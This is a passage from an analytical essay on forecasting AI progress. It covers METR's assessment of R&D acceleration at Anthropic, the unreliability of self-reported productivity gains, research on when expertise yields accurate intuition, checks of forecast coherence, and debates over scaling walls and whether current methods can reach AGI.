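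Multiplying every deadline by three also makes a forecast much harder to disprove. It adds only a year to a six-month prediction, but six years to a three-year one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI able to invent new scientific hypotheses of the highest quality was probably three to five years away. Tripling that would allow any date up to 2040, a range too wide to correct the forecast much. Giving someone credit for getting the direction right doesn't help much either. Simon was right that machines would do more and more human work, but his twenty-year deadline would have passed in 2025 even if it had been tripled.

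Some people who forecast a specific measurement have been too cautious. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for eight hours by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that length in February 2026, if a 50% success rate is enough. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. If the horizon was about one working week in September 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach two weeks about a year earlier than he expected.

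## Do people inside the laboratories know better?

Employees of AI companies know things outside forecasters have to guess. They use new models before release, know which training runs failed and how much compute each run used, and see unpublished tests of training methods. An insider's timeline deserves extra weight if this information is a good guide to the future and the insider reports it fairly. Outsiders had little evidence on either point until 5 November 2026, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic.

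### What employees can see

Insiders' biggest advantage is probably early access to models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Someone who plotted only released models would miss the most recent part of the trend.

Including Anthropic's unreleased models changes the interpretation of its progress, as Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI). A forecaster who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that Anthropic otherwise progressed at its old rate. The unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which makes a lasting change of pace more likely.

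Whether progress has jumped once or sped up matters a lot for a forecast. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year and AGI requires another 40 points. At that rate, AGI is four years away. A one-off gain of 5 points would reduce that to three and a half years, while a doubled rate would reduce it to two.

Employees also learn from failures. If a company tries four new training methods and only one works, outsiders see an improvement and may expect another soon, while the staff know that three attempts failed and perhaps why.

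Most employees probably see only part of this, though. METR worked mainly with the two researchers it believed knew the most at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. An engineer on another team may know little more than an outsider about the company's overall pace.

### How METR measured the acceleration

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the efficiency of past recipes. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended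 on the redacted information.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's staff weighed this result alongside non-public evidence. Most concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

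| Estimate of acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The first figure is lower than METR's because it leaves out the newest unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

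The third row may matter most. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. By changing that assumption, METR got factors from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

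METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other developers' models, which could make the comparison misleading.

METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, and hadn't asked to. Its analysis was independent, but the scores were Anthropic's.

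### How METR inferred the cause

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would progress without AI, so METR had to reason partly by elimination. Its staff thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out and progress depends on growing compute. For progress to speed up that much, some input would probably have to grow much faster. METR had the company's figures for training compute and was confident that training compute didn't explain the change.

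Causes other than AI, such as hiring and better management of experiments, were still possible. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of it by October 2026. It guessed that AI's share was then about 80%. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. For this account to be right, AI's contribution must have grown while the other causes became less important, which is plausible but hard to verify. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from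 AI.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra notes. She works at METR but took no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted report.

Cotra instead works out how much faster researchers would have to be if AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, recipes have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the labour needed rises with the square of this speed-up, to 4 to 9 times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that researchers now need to be about 10 times as fast.

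This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees report, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends heavily on how much weight labour is given relative to experimental compute. To make recipes improve three times as fast, a company would need about 5 times as much labour if labour had two-thirds of the weight, 9 times if it had half and 27 times if it had a third. If employees had reported a fivefold or 25-fold gain, that could have seemed to confirm the calculation just as well.

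### Did METR show that nothing will slow progress down?

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It said it wasn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

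Forecasters should therefore treat this as a failure to find an obstacle, by people who had unusually good access but only 11 weeks. It gives them reason to doubt forecasts that progress will stall in 2027, but little help in deciding between AGI arriving in 2035 and in 2050, because compute, data or money could still run short after the 12 months that METR considered.

### Ways the estimate could be wrong

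METR lists reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration, including that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the company's normal pace was 13 points a year, the ratio would be only about 1.5, and part of the increase attributed to AI would be a recovery from the slow period.

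The index also focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic could double its pace on these tasks while progressing more slowly on choosing which experiments to run. OpenAI's data on real research tasks already show how much benchmark results can differ from performance in everyday work.

The estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and more automation could speed up research again. METR also saw signs that the index sometimes grew more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

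The redactions are harder to allow for. METR explains in the opening note to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

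In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists the same limitations but still considers the central finding significant. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. That is a reason to trust its judgement, because people who change their minds after seeing private data are more convincing than people whose expectations the data confirmed. But the two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. If both researchers held the same mistaken assumption about how to measure progress, METR may have adopted it.

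### What Anthropic said in public and in private

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

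No one can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In a filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company already has.

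METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

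Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. In his full statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

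McCandlish's second reason may well be sincere, and it makes the problem hard to solve. The evidence that would best show outsiders why research is speeding up would also be the most useful to competitors.

### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

Employees' own estimates of their productivity are much easier to publish than data on unreleased models, but much less reliable. METR demonstrated this in a 2025 trial. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had actually made them 19% slower.

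This means that for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers took about 119 minutes with AI and thought they had taken about 80. They believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they had done every task themselves.

The trial tested the AI tools of early 2025, and METR started a second trial that August. METR (2026) recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, and paid them $50 an hour. This time the returning developers were about 18% faster with AI and the new ones about 4% faster, but both estimates were very uncertain. The true gain could have been much larger, because by then the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were often missing from the experiment. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, which makes its benefit harder to measure. METR therefore decided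 to change the study's design.

Surveys avoid this difficulty but bring back the problem of self-assessment. METR (2026) surveyed AI users about their work around March 2026 and asked separately about speed and the value of what they produced. The two can differ because someone who writes twice as many programs may find the extra ones less valuable. METR considers surveys useful because they are cheap and can cover questions that are otherwise very hard to study. Its most serious concern is that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

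Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and interviewed 53 people in detail, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). The engineers said they got more done with AI but could fully delegate at most 20% of their work.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a later staff survey. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey's results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions weren't detailed enough, and their framing could have influenced the answers. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It thought Anthropic's wider argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, which is what METR reported six months later.

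The most dramatic figures come from informal Slack polls in which the company's staff voted with emoji. In October 2026 they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR called the answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and speeding up employees doesn't necessarily speed up the company as much.

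An average can also hide how most people answered. If nine employees say 5 and one says 75, the average is 12. In an earlier Anthropic system card, the median self-reported gain was 2 times and the average was over 3, according to a comment quoted on wunan's Shortform.

Employees may also think mainly of the tasks where AI helps most. Someone who spends half the week coding and now codes 12 times as fast, but does everything else at the old speed, finishes the week's work only about 1.8 times as fast.

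The 2025 trial shows that self-reports can be badly wrong, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the polls entirely. The developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119/80). If Anthropic's staff overestimated their gain by the same factor, the true gain would be about 8 times, which is still very large. This correction is only illustrative, because there is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools.

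Records of what people produce are harder to distort by wishful thinking. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024, though it thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, used the figure in several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, as long as each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

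### Interests and shared assumptions

Anthropic had a commercial reason to look as if it was speeding up. KSL reports that the company planned to go public in November 2026, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Investors pay more for a business that seems to be pulling ahead.

But the August risk report erred in the other direction. A company close to a threshold in its own safety policy has a reason to choose the lower number, and so does one that wants to avoid attracting regulators. To correct for bias, outsiders therefore need to ask what an AI company would gain from each claim, instead of marking down every claim it makes.

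Employees can be biased even if they don't want to mislead anyone. People who expect AGI soon have more reason than skeptics to join a company that is trying to build it. Once they join, they see the same internal charts and hear the same arguments as their colleagues, so a thousand employees who agree on a date may provide little more evidence than a few would.

These biases don't cancel the advantage of better information. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a well-informed outsider, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR is right, the companies' reports were closer to the truth. But the same companies set the over-optimistic public deadlines for AI-written code, and information about the present doesn't always lead to good forecasts.

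Insiders' advantage probably shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Seeing a model a few months early helps a lot in predicting the next year, but hardly at all in judging whether AGI will arrive in 2040 or 2050.

Anthropic could help outsiders judge how well its staff can forecast AI progress. The data it showed METR included forecasts of how a future model would score. If the company published such forecasts after releasing the model, anyone could compare them with the actual scores and with outside forecasts made at the same time.

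## What separates a well-founded view from general familiarity with machine learning?

Working inside an AI company gives people better information, but neither that nor training neural networks for a living makes them good forecasters. Many of the researchers surveyed in 2022 gave future dates for things AI had already done. Psychologists who study expertise can explain why skill at one task often doesn't carry over to a related one.

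### When does experience make people accurate?

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying confident professionals who were wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that quick judgements become reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available clues predict what happens next, and people must get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those clues. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise appears only under particular conditions.

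Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Stock pickers don't meet both conditions, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information.

The same person can meet the conditions in one part of a job and not in another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst probably won't notice the difference, because a baseless hunch feels like a sound one. People's confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, so weak, redundant evidence can make them much too sure.

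Philip Tetlock's study of political experts is the best-known evidence about forecasting. He collected some 28,000 predictions. According to the magazine Cato Unbound, the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that Tetlock's original results covered at most five years. They then scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

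This suggests that skill at long-range forecasting is possible on some questions. But the study was small and rushed, and the researchers chose things that, unlike AI, change slowly, to give forecasters a chance.

### Three predictions about AI

The two conditions give very different answers depending on what someone is trying to predict.

| | Loss of a larger model | Benchmark scores next year | Date of AGI |
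|---|---|---|---|
| Is it regular? | Very, while the recipe stays the same | Fairly, but new training methods change the pace | Nobody knows how any measured trend relates to AGI |
| How soon does feedback come? | Hours for a small run, months for a large one | A year, for people who write down a number | It hasn't come yet |
| How many past cases are there? | Hundreds of training runs | Dozens of benchmarks | None |

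Machine-learning researchers get a lot of practice at the kind of prediction in the left-hand column. They could also practise the kind in the middle column, but most never make a formal forecast. Nobody has had any practice at the kind in the right-hand column, so a researcher's confidence about AGI may come from being good at a different kind of prediction.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but a forecaster can calculate instead. When clues are weak, formulas often beat people, mainly because they treat similar cases the same way, and this is a reason to take trend lines seriously. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better in 63 and experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

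A forecasting formula needs a measurable outcome, a set of similar past cases, and conditions stable enough for it to keep working. Predicting a date for AGI doesn't fully meet any of these requirements, so forecasters have to use judgement for many of their models' inputs.

### Questions to ask about any forecast

The first thing to check is what exactly the forecaster is predicting. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) contrasts this with most other AI forecasts, which did badly, and suggests the reason may be that chess has ratings while "machine intelligence" has no agreed measure. The claim that "AI is slowing down" has the same problem unless the forecaster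 names a score and the gain it will fall short of.

How far the forecast extends beyond the data also matters. Russell and Norvig had 30 years of ratings and looked two years ahead. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the term for error in the slope is then 2²/30 = 0.13, much smaller than the term for future surprises, which is 2. If someone uses seven years of time-horizon data to predict 2040, 14 years ahead, the slope term is 14²/7 = 28, twice the 14 for future surprises.

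People who know machine learning well should be better at distinguishing scaling laws, which assume a fixed training recipe, from trends in the best models, whose recipes change. Overall progress can speed up even while extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains under each recipe.

A forecaster should also give probabilities, and those for different dates should fit together. If the chance of an event in any one year is f, and stays the same, the chance that it happens within T years is:

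P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant 2% yearly chance of an event gives a 10% chance that it happens within five years, 18% within ten and 40% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of someone who says 50%, 60% and 60% for the same periods. Taken literally, these numbers mean that if the event hasn't happened after ten years, it can't happen in the next fifteen. A forecast that gives only a single date can't be checked for this kind of inconsistency.

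Forecasters should be able to say what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. METR's November results put models at about one week, so the first condition could be only a doubling or two away. Redwood Research similarly spelled out what Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" would mean in practice, so that people can judge whether it came true.

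Finally, it matters whether any of the person's earlier forecasts have resolved, especially forecasts on similar questions over a similar period. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a small panel of experts what research on AI forecasting needed most, checking past forecasts was among the top priorities.

Someone can fail all these tests and still be right, but an outsider can't distinguish that person from someone who guessed.

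### Should you expect to change your mind?

A coherent forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

Moves up and down don't have to be equally likely. Suppose you give AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and you think there is a 70% chance that next year's news will raise this to 50%. The other 30% of the time, your estimate has to fall to about 17%, because 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 16.7 = 40. So you can expect your timeline to get slightly shorter in most years, as long as you allow for an occasional large move the other way.

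The rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. If AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about 13.5 years away, so every year without AGI moves the median date a year later. A date that keeps slipping therefore isn't proof of a mistake, though people sometimes mock forecasters for always saying AGI is twenty years away.

Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system and the AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence have both moved much earlier since 2022, which suggests that people were slow to take in the evidence.

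Short runs can happen by chance, though. If forecasts are equally likely to move earlier or later, six moves in a row will all go the same way about 3% of the time, and shorter runs are more likely. The two groups also aren't independent tests. Both saw ChatGPT and then reasoning models, so one or two real surprises could have moved everyone's forecasts.

The AI Futures Project has changed the direction of its forecast revisions at least once. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier and reminded readers that they had promised to update "in both directions". But their two revisions since then, in August and November, also moved the dates earlier.

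Forecasters can also overreact. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes in their estimate should add up to p × (1 − p), on average, by the time the question resolves. For a starting estimate of 20%, that is 0.16. Someone who goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20% and then to 60% again has already reached 0.48, three times as much. One such case could be bad luck, but a forecaster who does this on many questions is probably reacting too strongly to news.

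### Did pre-training hit a wall in 2024?

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling pre-training had plateaued. Gary Marcus, who had been warning of a wall since 2022, said the reports confirmed that language models had reached diminishing returns. Sam Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

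Sutskever said at the NeurIPS conference that December that pre-training as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He expected something to replace it, and mentioned agents, synthetic data and using more compute when a model answers as possibilities.

These statements do poorly on the tests. Nobody gave a probability or named a score that would settle the matter. "Wall" could also mean at least four different things, and the evidence differs for each.

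| What "a wall" could mean | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Loss stops falling as scaling laws predict | Nothing public shows this, but companies rarely publish their losses |
| Good new text runs short | Plausible, though developers can repeat text or generate more |
| More pre-training isn't worth the money | Probably true of Orion in 2025, less clear afterwards |
| AI progress as a whole slows down | It sped up |

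OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was somewhat better than GPT-4o at many tasks, but it scored lower than o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, on competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within five months.

GPT-4.5's commercial disappointment isn't evidence that scaling laws had failed. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote at the time that each increase of 0.5 in GPT's version number meant roughly ten times the pre-training compute. By that estimate, compute grew about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also came later on the scaling curve, where each tenfold increase reduces loss by less.

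In Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected version of the Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's size lowers the predicted loss by 0.087, and another tenfold increase lowers it by 0.023, about a quarter as much. These aren't the real losses of GPT models, but even someone who trusted the scaling law completely should have expected a much smaller improvement. Readers could hardly tell from the reports of November 2024 whether scaling had hit a wall or was following the ordinary curve.

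Later evidence doesn't fully settle what happened to pre-training. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. He credited much of it to better pre-training and saw no limit ahead. But he was praising his own company's product, and "better" pre-training may also mean a new recipe, in which case the improvement is weak evidence of what more compute would have done for the old one.

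Epoch AI's index gives a rough independent check. On that index, models without reasoning training have gained about 6 points a year, compared with 8 a year for the best models before April 2024. Gains from pre-training may therefore have slowed a little. However, developers also use their best pre-trained models to build reasoning systems, so the lower figure could understate how much pre-training contributes.

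Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, largely because of reinforcement learning. Anyone who inferred from the trouble with Orion that AI in general was about to stall was wrong. Altman was right about overall progress, but his remark was too vague to earn much credit. Sutskever deserves the most credit because he said that one method was running out and expected others to take over, which they did within months. But he gave no date or probability that anyone could score.

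Some people handled this moment well. When Pimpale and colleagues published their agent forecasts in February 2025, they knew which training recipe their data covered and said that reasoning models might break the trend. Even extending Epoch AI's index in a straight line from September 2024 gave a much more accurate forecast than predicting a stall.

### Can current methods reach AGI?

A related claim is that today's AI lacks something essential, so scaling it up will never produce AGI. The evidence people quote most often is a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

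The 76% may be a share of fewer than the survey's 475 respondents, because AAAI (2025) let people choose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people, not 361. Two-thirds of all respondents worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students, so few can have seen a leading company's unreleased models.

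The wording of the survey question matters more than the numbers. TechSpot describes the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models, but the survey's phrase was "current AI approaches", which could also include reinforcement learning and other methods developers were already using. Respondents who think reasoning models are a new approach could have seen two years of rapid progress and found no evidence against their answer.

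"Unlikely" could also mean a 30% chance or a 1% chance, and the question had no date. A researcher could consistently believe that scaling alone won't be enough and that someone will find the missing ideas by 2030. The AI Impacts respondents, who answered around the same time, gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. The two surveys don't contradict each other if researchers expect new methods.

Another of the survey's results is even harder to test. About 62% of those who answered said that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques, meaning methods that follow explicit logical rules. Nobody has defined that percentage, so no result can show whether they were right. For example, if a language model writes a proof and a Lean program checks it, the system could be called 10% symbolic or 60%.

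The AAAI panel's specific criticisms are more useful. The Decoder lists weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory and causal reasoning. METR's results are evidence against any fixed limit on long tasks, since models went from tasks of a few hours to tasks of about a week in roughly a year. Continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience on the job, has no comparable public measurement. Researchers could measure it by giving an agent and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for a month and comparing how much each improves.

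Yann LeCun has made a mathematical argument against language models. They write one token at a time, so if each token has a probability e of being a fatal mistake, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P = (1 − e)^n

If a model makes one mistake per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer is almost never right. This calculation is correct if mistakes are independent and the model can't fix them, but reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. If an agent writes a million tokens during a long task and succeeds half the time, its rate of uncorrected mistakes must be below one in a million. The accumulation of mistakes makes long tasks hard, but it doesn't set a limit on how long they can be.

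LeCun's other main argument is that text leaves out most of what people learn from the physical world. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI broadly agrees, saying that an agent needs to interact with the world to acquire common sense. It also argues that passively watching video isn't enough, although LeCun's own research has relied heavily on video. But it says embodiment isn't strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect, so even researchers who think something is missing disagree about what it is.

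His one claim with a deadline, made in January 2025, is that something better will replace the current approach to language models in three to five years. People can check this between 2028 and 2030, though they'll have to agree on how different a model must be to count as a replacement.

Karpathy's scepticism is easier to test. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, he said AGI was about a decade away. When asked what was holding back coding agents, he replied, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). FutureSearch, which was sympathetic to his view, had contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines and had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its co-authors expected.

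Part of Karpathy's argument comes from his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla. He said that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last, and that Tesla had managed two or three in five years. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take seven to ten years. This is a forecasting method because it uses a quantity and a rate. The main doubt is whether one car company's experience applies to software agents, which can practise in simulation and whose mistakes are often easy to undo.

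The early evidence on how quickly AI agents will become reliable is mixed. In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand in November to having agents do about 80% of it in December. But on OpenAI's real research tasks, the 80% time horizon (the length of task that models complete 80% of the time) has hardly grown, as someone who expects reliability to improve slowly would predict.

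| Claim | What people can test now | What nobody can test yet |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling won't be enough (AAAI respondents) | Whether gains shrink when compute grows and the recipe stays the same | Whether something would still be missing at any scale |
| Mistakes build up (LeCun) | How fast success falls as tasks get longer | Whether some necessary tasks will always be too long |
| Text isn't enough (LeCun) | How well models trained mostly on text handle physical tasks | Whether human-level AI requires a different design |
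| Reliability takes a decade (Karpathy) | How long each extra "nine" takes | Whether reliable agents would amount to AGI |

If AGI needs advances that haven't been made yet, its date depends on how long they take to find, which trend lines don't measure. Past advances give only a rough idea. Suppose the last three big ones were deep learning in 2012, the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning training in 2024, an average of six years apart. If such advances arrive at random at that rate and AGI needs one more, the median wait is about four years. If it needs two, the median is ten years, with a 10% chance of less than about three years and a 10% chance of more than 23. Other people would choose different advances, and AI may now be shortening the gaps. The estimate depends most on how many advances are still missing, and neither side has a way to count them.
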